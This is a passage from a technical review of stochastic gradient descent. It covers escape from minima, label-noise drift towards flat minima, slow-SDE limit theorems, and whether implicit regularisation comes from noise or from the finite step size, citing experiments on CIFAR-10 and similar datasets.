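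This is strong evidence that the covariances matter, but weaker evidence for barrier crossing, because accuracy and sharpness cannot show whether the network crossed a barrier into another basin or moved along a valley to a flatter part of it. Later in the run, tr(HΣ) was about 10⁷ times smaller than at the start, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that SGD had reached minima it could hardly ever leave.

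### Saddle points and the reach of the theorems

SGD can leave a saddle point without climbing to a higher loss. Along a direction with curvature −γ, a displacement of size √η grows like e^(γt), so it reaches a fixed size after about (1/(2γ)) log(1/η) units of continuous time. With γ = 1 and η = 0.01, this takes about 2.3 units, or 230 steps.

*On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* proves this saddle-point rate for the SDE, and also that the SDE takes about exp(C/η) steps to leave a minimum, for some constant C. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove the saddle-point rate for SGD itself. Even the longer horizon of Li and Wang is too short to extend either result to SGD.

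Both results also require noise in every direction, which is impossible when parameters outnumber training examples. Barbieri and colleagues require noise in only one fixed direction. If that noise stays above some positive level throughout a bounded region, the SDE's mean exit time from the region is at most exponential in B/η. They also prove a lower bound on the mean exit time that requires no minimum amount of noise, but it grows only in proportion to B/η.

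The bounds are far apart. For f = x²/2 with Σ₁ = 1 and η/B = 0.01, they put the mean time to travel a distance of 1 from 0 between 100 and about e^1600. The integral for V gives e^100 for the same mean time.

A process can leave a bounded region around a minimum without moving to another basin. For example, if f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y²/2 and constant noise acts only on y, a process that starts at the minimum (1, 0) eventually leaves any ball around it. But x stays at 1, so the process never reaches the other minimum at (−1, 0).

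### Escape times without the SDE

Large-deviation theory can be applied to SGD's steps directly, without the approximation theorem. It estimates the probability of a very rare event from the most likely way it can happen. For SGD crossing a barrier, this is typically a long run of steps whose noise happens to point uphill.

In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (2025), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues use the theory to prove that SGD needs about e^(A/η) steps on average to reach the global minimum. To find A, they draw a graph of the minima and saddle points and give each move between neighbours a weight. With isotropic Gaussian noise of variance σ², the weight is zero for a downhill move and 2Δf/σ² for a move that raises the loss by Δf, as in Kramers' formula.

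Their example has two parameters and three minima in a row. SGD starts at the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a trap on the other. The trap is deeper than the middle minimum, and the climb from the trap to the last barrier before the global minimum determines A, even though some runs never enter the trap. In simulations with 500 runs at each learning rate, the average time to reach the global minimum grew with 1/η at close to the predicted rate.

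With other noise, the answer can differ from the SDE's. In one dimension, large-deviation theory replaces the factor 2f′/Σ in the integral with the positive number p that satisfies

E[exp(−p g)] = 1,

where g is the minibatch gradient at x. For Gaussian noise, p is exactly 2f′/Σ. For the two parabolas, p is larger. At η = 0.005, the exponent for first reaching a distance of 0.5 from the minimum is about 27.5, compared with 25 for the SDE, so the SDE's escape time is about 12 times too short. As the distance approaches 1, the true exponent goes to infinity, because SGD never gets that far. This error does not disappear as η shrinks. The exponents are 0.1375/η and 0.125/η, so the ratio between the two escape times keeps growing.

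Azizian and colleagues still assume noise in every direction, so their theorem doesn't cover networks with more parameters than examples.

In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) instead ask how long SGD is almost certain to stay in a basin. They study one-dimensional SGD whose noise has finite variance and doesn't depend on x. If the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η², SGD ends near the minimum of its starting basin with a probability that approaches 1 as η shrinks. However, if it starts very close to a maximum, it can linger there.

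The upper limit is 1/η² steps because the noise is unlikely to clear a barrier in a single step within that time. Such a jump requires noise of size about 1/η, and if the noise has finite variance, the probability of this at each step is much smaller than η² for small η. At η = 0.1, however, the range between 1/η and 1/η² is only 10 to 100 steps, so the theorem is of little use for long training runs at such learning rates.

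### Early exploration, then freezing

The escape formulas all assume a fixed landscape in which SGD has already settled near a minimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that the valley where SGD ends up is determined earlier, while the loss is still falling. They trained a small network on MNIST, copied it at many points during the run, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Because this method has no sampling noise, each copy descends into whichever valley lies below it.

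Copies taken early in training ended at different solutions, and those taken later ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss. Copies taken after a certain point, called the freezing time, all made nearly the same mistakes on the test set. In most settings, the network reached this point by the time it classified every training example correctly.

They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. When η/B was larger, freezing came later in continuous time and the final solutions were flatter. Test accuracy varied little, so the experiment is better evidence about flatness than about generalisation. Part of the measured flatness comes from the rescaling of ReLU weights, although Yang and colleagues argue that this affects all the copies similarly.

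They explain the pattern with a model of two equally deep valleys. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the escape time within each valley follows the formula of Xie and colleagues. The valleys meet at a sharp ridge, so the noise does not vanish on the way up.

Early on, the process often crosses the ridge between the two valleys and spends more time in the flatter one. Later, crossings become so rare that the process stays in whichever valley it is in.

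In this model, stronger noise has two opposing effects. At a given stage of training, it weakens the preference for the flat valley by lowering both exponents and bringing them closer together. But it also delays freezing until the barrier is higher, where the preference is stronger. The second effect is slightly larger, so the odds of ending in the flat valley grow as the noise strength to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ is the ratio of the two curvatures. For γ = 2, doubling the noise multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. This dependence is much weaker than the exponential one in the escape formulas, and it doesn't rely on exponentially rare events.

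### Do trained networks hop between basins?

The copying experiment is good evidence that noise early in training affects where SGD ends up, and that this effect largely disappears later. It does not show that SGD climbs over barriers. High on a slope, a small sideways push can change which valley the parameters descend into without any climb. Solutions that make different mistakes may also lie in different parts of one connected valley.

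Yang and colleagues do find separate valleys in another sense. Independent runs from the same starting point ended in distinct clusters, and the loss rose along interpolation paths between them. A different path could still go around such a barrier. Xie and colleagues cite work by Draxler and colleagues, who found that essentially flat paths connect the minima of deep networks, as do other paths with high saddle points.

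The experiments in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* leave the same ambiguity. When training switched from batches of 2,048 to batches of 128, the weights moved away from the sharp region where they had started, but the distance they travelled is not evidence of a crossing. Adding isotropic noise to large-batch training did not reproduce the better results of small-batch training, even though the noise was tuned so that the weights travelled about as far.

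Xie and colleagues leave the flat paths out of their theory, arguing that a direction without curvature has no noise and so no diffusion. But two minima joined by such a path belong to the same valley, and SGD could move from one to the other without crossing a barrier.

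## How does noise move SGD along a valley of equally good minima?

When a model has more parameters than training examples, the parameter settings that fit every example exactly tend to form a valley of equally good minima. Fitting n examples puts n conditions on the D parameters, which typically leaves a smooth, connected surface with D − n dimensions. Gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches on this surface, but some kinds of noise make SGD drift steadily along it towards flatter minima.

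### Why random noise produces a steady drift

In a straight valley with the loss f = ½h(s)r², s is the position along the floor, r is the signed distance from it, and h(s) is the curvature of the walls. Every point with r = 0 is a minimum. Away from the floor, the loss also has a slope along the valley, ½h′(s)r². If the valley narrows as s grows, this slope pushes SGD towards the wider part on both sides of the floor, because r² is the same for r and −r. The noise moves SGD to the left as often as to the right, so the sideways displacements average out, but the pushes along the valley add up.

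SGD moves much faster across the valley than along it. The distance r settles into a stationary fluctuation within about 1/(ηh) steps. By the balance equation HC + CH = ηΣ, the average of r² is ηΣ/(2h), where Σ is the variance of the noise across the valley. Multiplying the average slope along the valley by the learning rate gives a drift of η²Σh′/(4h) per step, so a noticeable move takes about η^−2 steps.

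In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) worked out this mechanism for label noise, where every step adds a fresh random perturbation to the training targets. Suppose the model predicts ŷᵢ(x) on training example i, the loss is ½(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², and each step uses one example and randomly adds +1 or −1 to its target. Where the model fits the original targets exactly, the gradient is ±∇ŷᵢ, so Σ is the average of ∇ŷᵢ∇ŷᵢᵀ over the examples. The Hessian H is the same average, because its other term is multiplied by the prediction errors, which are zero, so Σ = H everywhere on the surface.

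With Σ = H, the balance equation gives C = (η/2)I in the directions that leave the surface. SGD fluctuates equally far in all of them, however steep they are. Averaging the second-order term of the gradient over these fluctuations gives (η/4)∇tr H, and the average drift per step is

−(η²/4)∇∥ tr H,

where ∇∥ is the part of the gradient that points along the surface. For label noise of variance δ² and batch size B, the drift is δ²/B times as large. At an exact fit, tr H is the average of |∇ŷᵢ|², so the drift favours solutions whose predictions change little when the weights change.

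*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives the constant as ¼ in its formal corollary but ½ in its informal introduction. They differ by a factor of two because the introduction takes the covariance across the valley to be ηI instead of (η/2)I. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) also obtains ¼ for small η.

### The two-weight network

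The minima of ½(uv − 1)² form the curve uv = 1, on which tr H = u² + v². The trace is about 16 at (4, ¼) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point on that branch. Label noise should therefore move SGD from (4, ¼) towards (1, 1).

A short calculation confirms this and checks the constant. Let e be the prediction error including the label noise, so that e = uv − 1 ± 1. One step replaces u by u − ηev and v by v − ηeu, and therefore

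u² − v² becomes (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²).

Near the curve, e² averages slightly more than 1, so each step multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − η². A drift of −(η²/4)∇∥ tr H gives exactly this rate, and replacing the ¼ with ½ would double it. At η = 0.01, SGD takes roughly 50,000 steps to move from (4, ¼) to (1.025, 0.976).

The standard SDE gives the same answer, with u² − v² decaying deterministically as e^(−ηt). The movement along the valley takes about 500 units of continuous time, far longer than the period over which the general theorems give a useful error bound.

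### The limit theorem

Gradient flow leaves u² − v² unchanged, so its value determines where on the curve gradient flow ends. Li, Wang and Arora use the same idea for general losses. They define Φ(x) as the point where gradient flow from x reaches the surface, and follow Φ(x) instead of x. Moving along gradient flow does not change Φ, so the strong pull towards the surface drops out of the calculation. Itô's formula then shows that the noise causes both random motion and a drift along the surface. The method comes from a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger. Li, Wang and Arora added explicit formulas for the derivatives of Φ and a way to apply the theorem to SGD.

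Their theorem assumes that

- the loss has three continuous derivatives, and its local minima form a smooth surface
- the rank of the Hessian is the same all over the surface and equals the number of directions that leave it
- gradient flow from any point near the surface ends on the surface
- the limiting equation has a solution that never leaves this neighbourhood.

Then, for any fixed T, the distribution of SGD's weights after T/η² steps converges to the distribution of Y(T) as η goes to 0, where Y solves an SDE on the surface. Later papers call this equation the slow SDE. It does not contain the learning rate, so it is a limit of SGD, unlike the standard SDE. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how small η has to be for the approximation to be accurate.

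To write the slow SDE down, let P be the projection onto the directions along the surface, and measure slow time as τ = η²k after k steps. If the noise along the surface is uncorrelated with the noise across it, then

dY = PΣ^½ dW − ½P∇tr(SH)dτ + a term that keeps Y on the curved surface.

The matrix S solves HS + SH = Σ⊥, where Σ⊥ is the covariance of the noise perpendicular to the surface, and S is held constant when taking the gradient. Label noise has no component along the surface, so the random term disappears. In the perpendicular directions S = ½I, which gives the deterministic equation dY/dτ = −¼∇∥ tr H.

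With isotropic noise, Y also moves randomly along the surface, and its drift is −¼∇∥ log det H, where the determinant is over the directions that leave the surface. Li, Wang and Arora's corollary for this case has ½ instead of ¼, which conflicts with their own theorem. The Gibbs formula supports ¼ because it makes the density along the valley proportional to 1/√(det H), which is the stationary density of Brownian motion with the ¼ drift.

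For other kinds of noise, S changes along the surface, and the drift need not lower any fixed measure of sharpness. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

The two-weight network with label noise satisfies the theorem's assumptions, even though its gradient is not Lipschitz. But changing its target from 1 to 0 violates them. The minima are then the lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin, where the Hessian vanishes. Label noise drives SGD towards this point, because u² + v² is smallest there.

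### Shorter horizons and larger learning rates

The earlier result of Blanc and colleagues covers only η^−1.6 steps. In that time the drift moves the weights by about η² × η^−1.6 = η^0.4, which goes to zero with η. At η = 0.0001, the weights move about 0.025 in 2.5 million steps, and moving a distance of 1 takes about 100 million. The result therefore shows which exact fits SGD starts to leave, but not where it goes after that.

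Blanc and colleagues ran longer experiments. In one, they trained small ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. Runs without label noise from five random initializations fitted the points with noticeably different curves, while ten runs with label noise found simpler, piecewise linear curves. In another, they recovered a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error fell quickly with or without label noise, but the test error went to zero only with label noise. The test error took much longer to fall, on a time scale proportional to η^−2, as the theory predicts.

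Damian and colleagues join many short stretches of training together. They prove that if SGD with label noise starts close to an exact fit, then with high probability it passes near an approximate stationary point of f + λR, where λ = ηδ²/B and

R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(I − ηH/2).

Each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes h/4 + ηh²/16 + … to R, so R approaches ¼ tr H for small η but penalises large eigenvalues more heavily at larger η. In the two-weight network at (4, ¼) with η = 0.1, the drift is about five times what ¼ tr H alone would give if the label noise is weak. The proof requires λ to be small, but a large batch can make it small without a small learning rate. The learning rate only has to stay below 2/ℓ by a fixed margin, where ℓ is an upper bound on the sharpness at exact fits. However, the theorem covers fewer kinds of noise than Li, Wang and Arora's does, and it does not describe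 the path that SGD takes.

Damian and colleagues also tested label noise on ResNet-18, starting from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but generalized poorly. The first, found by full-batch gradient descent, had a test accuracy of 76%. The second, found by first training the network on random labels, had a test accuracy of 48%. SGD with 20% of the labels randomly flipped at each step moved away from both solutions, and tr H fell as test accuracy rose. Its test accuracy matched that of ordinary SGD from a random start when it began at the first solution, and came within 1% when it began at the second.

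This is strong evidence that label noise can improve generalisation in a network that starts from a poor exact fit to the training data, but weaker evidence that the drop in curvature causes the improvement. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, so growth in the weights alone could have lowered tr H.

### Sparse regression

Noise most clearly helps generalisation in a problem where the flattest exact fit is also the right answer. Suppose each target is a linear function of d inputs, yᵢ = w*·zᵢ, but only κ of the coefficients in w* are nonzero. With n < d examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data. The model's coefficients are wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and SGD trains u and v. This model is called a diagonal linear network because each input has its own weights and the inputs do not mix.

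If every input is +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is 4 times the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is at least |wⱼ|, with equality exactly when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero. Minimising the trace over all exact fits therefore minimises the sum of the |wⱼ|, which is the ℓ₁ norm of w. Statisticians have long used this norm to recover sparse coefficients.

Li, Wang and Arora prove that label noise leads SGD to the true coefficients from about κ ln d examples. This holds from almost every starting point, with a small enough constant learning rate η and T/η² steps for some T. The correct solution complicates the proof because it lies on the edge of the surface, where some weights are zero and the limit theorem's assumptions fail.

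By comparison, gradient descent in the kernel regime needs a number of examples proportional to d. In this regime, the initial weights are so large that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. The expected test loss is at least (1 − n/d)|w*|², so with d = 10,000 and n = 1,000 it is at least 90% of the loss of a model that always predicts zero.

This gap depends on the large initial weights. Gradient descent from very small initial weights also favours solutions with a small ℓ₁ norm, so it can find the sparse solution without label noise. Label noise removes the dependence on the starting point. The theorem doesn't quantify how large T is or how small the learning rate must be, so learning from fewer examples may take a great many steps.

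*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) had already proved a similar result for coefficients of 0 or 1. The proof requires about κ² examples, very strong label noise, and a learning rate that falls in three stages. With κ = 50 and d = 10,000, κ² is 2,500 and κ ln d is about 460, ignoring constants.

They also proved that isotropic Gaussian noise fails in this model. When w* = 0 and n ≤ d/3, with high probability the Gibbs distribution has infinite total mass at every temperature, so the process has no stationary distribution. The two-weight network has the same problem. For each value of u, integrating exp(−2f/η) over v gives a multiple of 1/|u|, whose integral over all u is infinite. The valley narrows as u grows, but too slowly to keep the process from wandering ever further out. Label noise pulls SGD back because the noise, ±(v, u), grows with the weights.

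HaoChen and colleagues found a similar contrast when training VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Adding label noise to large-batch training reduced the error by about 15 percentage points, to the level of small-batch training, while Gaussian noise with a tuned variance reduced it by only about 2 points.

### Momentum, local SGD and Adam

Momentum changes the speed of the drift but not its direction. Damian and colleagues find that momentum β multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for the common choice β = 0.9. Momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by the same factor, so plain SGD with a ten times larger learning rate would have the same λ. This agrees with a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues, described in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025), that SGD has the same slow SDE with and without momentum. Gu and colleagues derived a slow SDE for local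 SGD, in which several machines train separate copies of a model and periodically average the weights.

Adam, the usual optimizer for training language models, changes the direction of the drift. It divides each parameter's step by the root mean square of that parameter's recent gradients. With label noise, the mean square is proportional to the diagonal entry Hⱼⱼ of the Hessian, so Adam divides by a multiple of √Hⱼⱼ. The drift then involves the sum of ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ, which is twice the gradient of the sum of √Hⱼⱼ. Li, Wen and Lyu prove that Adam's slow equation can come to rest only where the sum of √Hⱼⱼ is stationary along the surface. For SGD, the corresponding quantity is tr H, the sum of the Hⱼⱼ.

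The difference hardly matters on the curve uv = 1, because Adam's measure, |u| + |v|, is also smallest at (1, 1). In sparse regression, Adam's measure is the sum of √|wⱼ| instead of the sum of |wⱼ|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly. Li, Wen and Lyu tested this with d = 10,000 and κ = 50. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's fell more gradually as they added examples.

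But the experiment also casts some doubt on this explanation. Li, Wen and Lyu tried variants of Adam with other exponents in place of the square root. Even with a small exponent, which makes the penalty almost the same as SGD's, the test loss dropped just as suddenly.

In a second experiment, which trained a network to recover a low-rank matrix, Adam reached a smaller sum of √Hⱼⱼ than SGD, as predicted, but a larger tr H and a higher test error. Earlier work had linked a small tr H to low rank for this problem.

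Their approximation theorem does bound the error: over T/η² steps, the expected values of smooth test functions under Adam and its slow SDE differ by at most about η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors. At η = 0.0001, η^0.25 is still 0.1. The theorem also requires 1 − β₂, the weight Adam gives to the newest squared gradient, to shrink like η². At the common settings η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, 1 − β₂ is 1,000 times η². Finally, the theorem assumes that the surface of minima is bounded, which excludes both uv = 1 and the diagonal networks in the experiment.

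### When every example fits exactly

Ordinary minibatch noise, unlike label noise, vanishes where the model fits the data exactly, and the drift vanishes with it. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024), Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier prove that minibatch noise alone produces no movement along the surface on the η^−2 scale, for a version of SGD in which each example enters the minibatch independently. Combining minibatch noise with label noise changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

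Minibatch noise can still affect which exact fit SGD reaches, because it acts on the way there. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study this for diagonal networks whose weights start at α. Gradient flow ends at the exact fit that minimises a certain function of w. For small α this function behaves like the ℓ₁ norm, and for large α like the squared ℓ₂ norm, which does not favour sparse solutions. With minibatch noise, the SDE ends where gradient flow would have ended from the smaller starting scale

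α exp(−2ηaⱼ ∫f dt),

where aⱼ is the mean square of input j and the integral runs over the whole of training. The longer the loss stays high, the sparser the solution.

The theorem describes an SDE with a simplified noise covariance and holds with high probability if η is below an explicit bound. Pesme and colleagues also ran SGD itself, on problems with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 nonzero coefficients. Its solutions had a lower validation loss than those of gradient descent across a range of starting scales.

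The effect can be tiny if training converges quickly. For example, if the two-weight network is trained on inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 2, it fits both examples exactly on the curve uv = 1. The minibatch noise at B = 1 is ±1.5(uv − 1)(v, u), which vanishes on the curve. Starting from (4, ½) at η = 0.01, the SDE reduces u² − v² by about 0.03% before it reaches the curve and stops. Label noise of any strength would eventually reduce u² − v² to nearly zero.

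Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, still adds noise when the model fits the data exactly, and it moves SGD along the valley faster than label noise does. It changes the average gradient directly, without first building up fluctuations across the valley. Shalova and colleagues show that for weak noise of variance σ² the drift takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, compared with 1/(η²σ²) for label noise. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 100,000 steps. Dropout can also lead SGD to a different minimum. In a diagonal network, dropout on the inputs penalises a weighted sum of wⱼ² instead of |wⱼ|, so it does not favour sparse coefficients.

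Ordinary SGD can produce the label-noise drift if the training data contain the same input with different targets. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise of ±δ is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with target y + δ and the other with target y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the minibatch noise never vanishes.

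## Is the regularisation due to noise or to the finite step?

The explanations so far attribute SGD's preference for flat minima to its noise, but a rival explanation is the length of its steps. Even without noise, gradient descent at a finite learning rate does not quite follow gradient flow, so it can end at a different minimum.

### The modified loss

Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, looks for a continuous flow that passes through the iterates of a discrete method. On f = ax²/2, where each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − aη, this flow must decay at the rate

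−log(1 − aη)/η = a + a²η/2 + a³η²/3 + …

The first term is gradient flow, and the second is the drift correction from the order-2 theorem. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, keep these two terms for a general loss. Gradient descent then approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss f + (η/4)|∇f|². They interpret the added term as a penalty on steep regions.

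The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an experiment to recover the penalty's coefficient from a single full-batch step. The experiment subtracts the change gradient flow would produce from that step, because the step itself equals −η∇f and subtracting −η∇f would leave zero.

For the two-weight network, the modified loss is f × (1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)), which favours small weights. Barrett and Dherin simulated this network and found that larger learning rates led to exact fits with smaller weights. But the penalty and its gradient vanish at every exact fit, so they affect only the path gradient descent takes to reach one. The penalty also cannot move gradient descent out of a local minimum, because every local minimum of f is also a local minimum of the modified loss.

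The series above converges only if aη is below 1. When aη is above 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step, which no gradient flow can do. The |∇f|² term also cannot explain why small batches often generalise better, because it does not depend on the batch size.

### One shuffled epoch

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to SGD that uses every example once per epoch. Let F₁, …, Fₘ be the losses of the m minibatches. Starting from x, one epoch moves the weights by

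−mη∇f + η² Σⱼ Σₖ ∇²Fⱼ∇Fₖ + terms of size (mη)³,

where k runs over the minibatches that come before j. The double sum appears because the earlier steps have already shifted the point at which SGD computes each gradient. Every order of the minibatches has a reverse, so the average over all orders is half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k:

(η²/2)(m²∇²f∇f − Σⱼ ∇²Fⱼ∇Fⱼ).

Gradient flow on f over the same time produces the first of these terms. The second is there because no minibatch ever follows itself, and gradient flow reproduces it if the loss becomes

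f + (η/4m) Σⱼ |∇Fⱼ|².

SGD's average position therefore follows a loss that penalises the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients. To split the penalty, write each ∇Fⱼ as ∇f plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish, leaving |∇f|² plus the mean squared deviation. Averaged over all ways of dividing the data into minibatches, the mean squared deviation is tr Σ, the total variance of the gradient noise. The penalty is thus

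(η/4)|∇f|² + (η/4) tr Σ.

The first part is Barrett and Dherin's. The second is proportional to η/B when the minibatch is a small part of the data.

With independent draws, a minibatch can be drawn twice in a row, and the same calculation leaves only the |∇f|² part. The earlier example with losses x² and 0 shows the difference. At η = 0.1, a shuffled epoch always multiplies x by 0.8, while two independent draws multiply it by 0.81 on average. The corresponding modified losses give factors of 0.803 and 0.811, respectively.

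### A penalty on Σ is not diffusion

The penalty on tr Σ is part of the drift. It pushes every run the same way, towards lower gradient variance, and has no effect where tr Σ is constant, as with the two parabolas, for which Σ is the same everywhere. Diffusion spreads runs apart even when tr Σ is constant, and its effect on the loss depends on how Σ aligns with the Hessian.

Shuffling also weakens the diffusion, as in the earlier example of the two parabolas. Smith and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of minibatches, the random displacement over an epoch is only of size η², the same order as the penalty's effect. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) measured this cancellation of noise during training and found that it disappears when sampling is with replacement.

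Yet the penalty and the diffusion can have the same effect. Return to the two-weight network with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 2. At B = 1, a step on the example with input z multiplies u² − v² by exactly

1 − η²z⁴(uv − 1)².

The average of z⁴ is 8.5, which is the squared mean of z² (6.25) plus the variance of z² (2.25). In the order-2 SDE, the 6.25 comes from the drift correction and the 2.25 from the diffusion. In the modified loss for shuffled data, all 8.5 comes from the penalty. To leading order, the SDE and the modified loss predict the same movement of u² − v².

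By Itô's formula, they also agree on any other quantity that gradient flow on every minibatch loss leaves unchanged. In a ReLU network, one such quantity is the difference between the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. For these quantities, attributing the effect to the noise or to the finite step is a matter of convention.

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) claims that SGD penalises tr Σ under independent draws too, and attributes better generalisation to this penalty. The claim is wrong about SGD's average position at this order, but it correctly describes how the conserved quantities move.

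### The n-step experiment

*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), an earlier paper by Smith and De with Erich Elsen, attributed the regularisation to noise. Smith and colleagues expected two runs with the same temperature η/B to benefit equally from noise, as long as noise dominated the training. They tested this with n-step SGD, which takes n steps with learning rate η/n on the same minibatch before moving to the next.

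To leading order in η, the n smaller steps together have the same mean and covariance as one ordinary step, so both algorithms have the same standard SDE. If SGD follows that SDE, the test accuracy at a given η should not depend on n. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that each step follows the modified loss of its own minibatch, with a penalty proportional to that step's learning rate. Splitting the step therefore shrinks the penalty coefficient from η/4 to η/(4n), so under the finite-step view accuracy should depend on η/n.

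Smith and colleagues trained a 16-4 Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with B = 32. They tried a range of learning rates for each n and averaged the best five of seven runs. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16, although 16-step SGD made 16 times as many updates. Accuracy also fell as n increased when they fixed the number of updates instead, and when they tuned both the learning rate and the number of epochs for each n. With larger n, training became unstable at a smaller η/n, which limited how strong the penalty could get.

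On Fashion-MNIST, a fully connected network reached similar accuracy for different n when η/n was the same, as the finite-step view predicts. In this experiment, n-step SGD lost almost no accuracy at its best learning rate.

These results are strong evidence that the standard SDE misses something important at these learning rates, but weaker evidence that noise does not matter. As n grows, n-step SGD does not approach the SDE. It approaches gradient flow on one minibatch loss after another, with the noise held fixed for a time η, whereas the SDE's noise changes at every instant. Under independent draws, matching the average move to order η² gives n-step SGD the drift

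−∇(f + (η/4n)|∇f|² − (1 − 1/n)(η/4) tr Σ).

The minus sign before tr Σ means that a larger n pushes SGD towards higher gradient variance. In the two-weight network this push counteracts the diffusion, and u² − v² shrinks about n times more slowly per minibatch. The drift caused by label noise slows by the same factor. A noise-based explanation that includes the order-2 terms therefore also predicts that n-step SGD will do worse.

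### Replacing the noise with a penalty

If a larger learning rate helps because of the penalty, adding the penalty to the loss should make up for a small learning rate. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a smaller Wide-ResNet. Ordinary SGD had its best test accuracy at η = 1/64. At η = 1/512, where the temperature is eight times lower, adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy significantly, and the best coefficient matched SGD's implicit coefficient at η = 1/64. On Fashion-MNIST, the best coefficient was eight times the value implied by the best learning rate, so the match does not hold in general.

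Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without minibatch sampling, using all 50,000 images in every step. With SGD's usual settings, full-batch training reached 75.42% validation accuracy, compared with 95.70% for SGD. Training for 3,000 steps instead of 300, with a new learning-rate schedule, raised this to 87.36%, and clipping large gradients raised it to 93.85%. Adding the penalty on minibatch gradients, computed over fixed blocks of 32 images, and doubling the learning rate brought it to 95.68%.

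This run still used random crops and flips of the images. Without them, full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 90.07% for SGD with a retuned learning rate. On a fixed data set with ten altered copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%.

These results show that good generalisation on CIFAR-10 does not require gradient noise, but noise may still play a part when SGD generalises well. Longer training and clipping produced about 18 of the 20 percentage points gained, before the penalty was added. The penalty contains the gradient variance, so this full-batch method still uses the information that minibatches would have supplied.

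Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, ran a similar test on four image data sets. They compared ResNet-18 trained with B = 128 and with B = 5,120, then added penalties to the large-batch training. One penalised the squared gradient norm of blocks of 128 images. The other did the same with labels drawn from the network's own predictions, which makes it a penalty on the trace of the Fisher matrix. Test accuracies were:

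| Data set | B = 128 | B = 5,120 | With gradient penalty | With Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% | 71.19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% | 40.25% |
| SVHN | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% | 93.72% |

The gradient penalty was less effective with large blocks. With blocks of 2,560 images, it gave only 64.23% on CIFAR-100 and 31.96% on Tiny-ImageNet, even after Novack and colleagues retuned its strength. Larger blocks shift the penalty's weight from tr Σ towards |∇f|², so this drop suggests that the variance part accounts for most of the penalty's benefit. The Fisher penalty was less sensitive to block size on Tiny-ImageNet, where it still gave 37.71%.

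### Epochs are long

The derivation for shuffled data requires mη to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, mη was about 24 at the best learning rate. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) lists typical training settings in which mη ranges from 0.004 to 470.

Beneventano drops the requirement that mη times the curvature be small, but still assumes that the weights move little within an epoch. The penalty on gradient variance then keeps its full strength only in flat directions and mostly fades in steep ones, where SGD behaves much as it would with independent draws. Because the penalty is part of the drift, it can push SGD off a saddle point without relying on diffusion, as long as the penalty has a nonzero slope along the direction in which the loss decreases.

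Beneventano also states that gradient descent and SGD with independent draws have the same expected trajectory, which is true only to the order of the calculation. Over η^−2 steps, label noise moves the average position of SGD far along a valley where gradient descent would stay still.

### Weighing the two explanations

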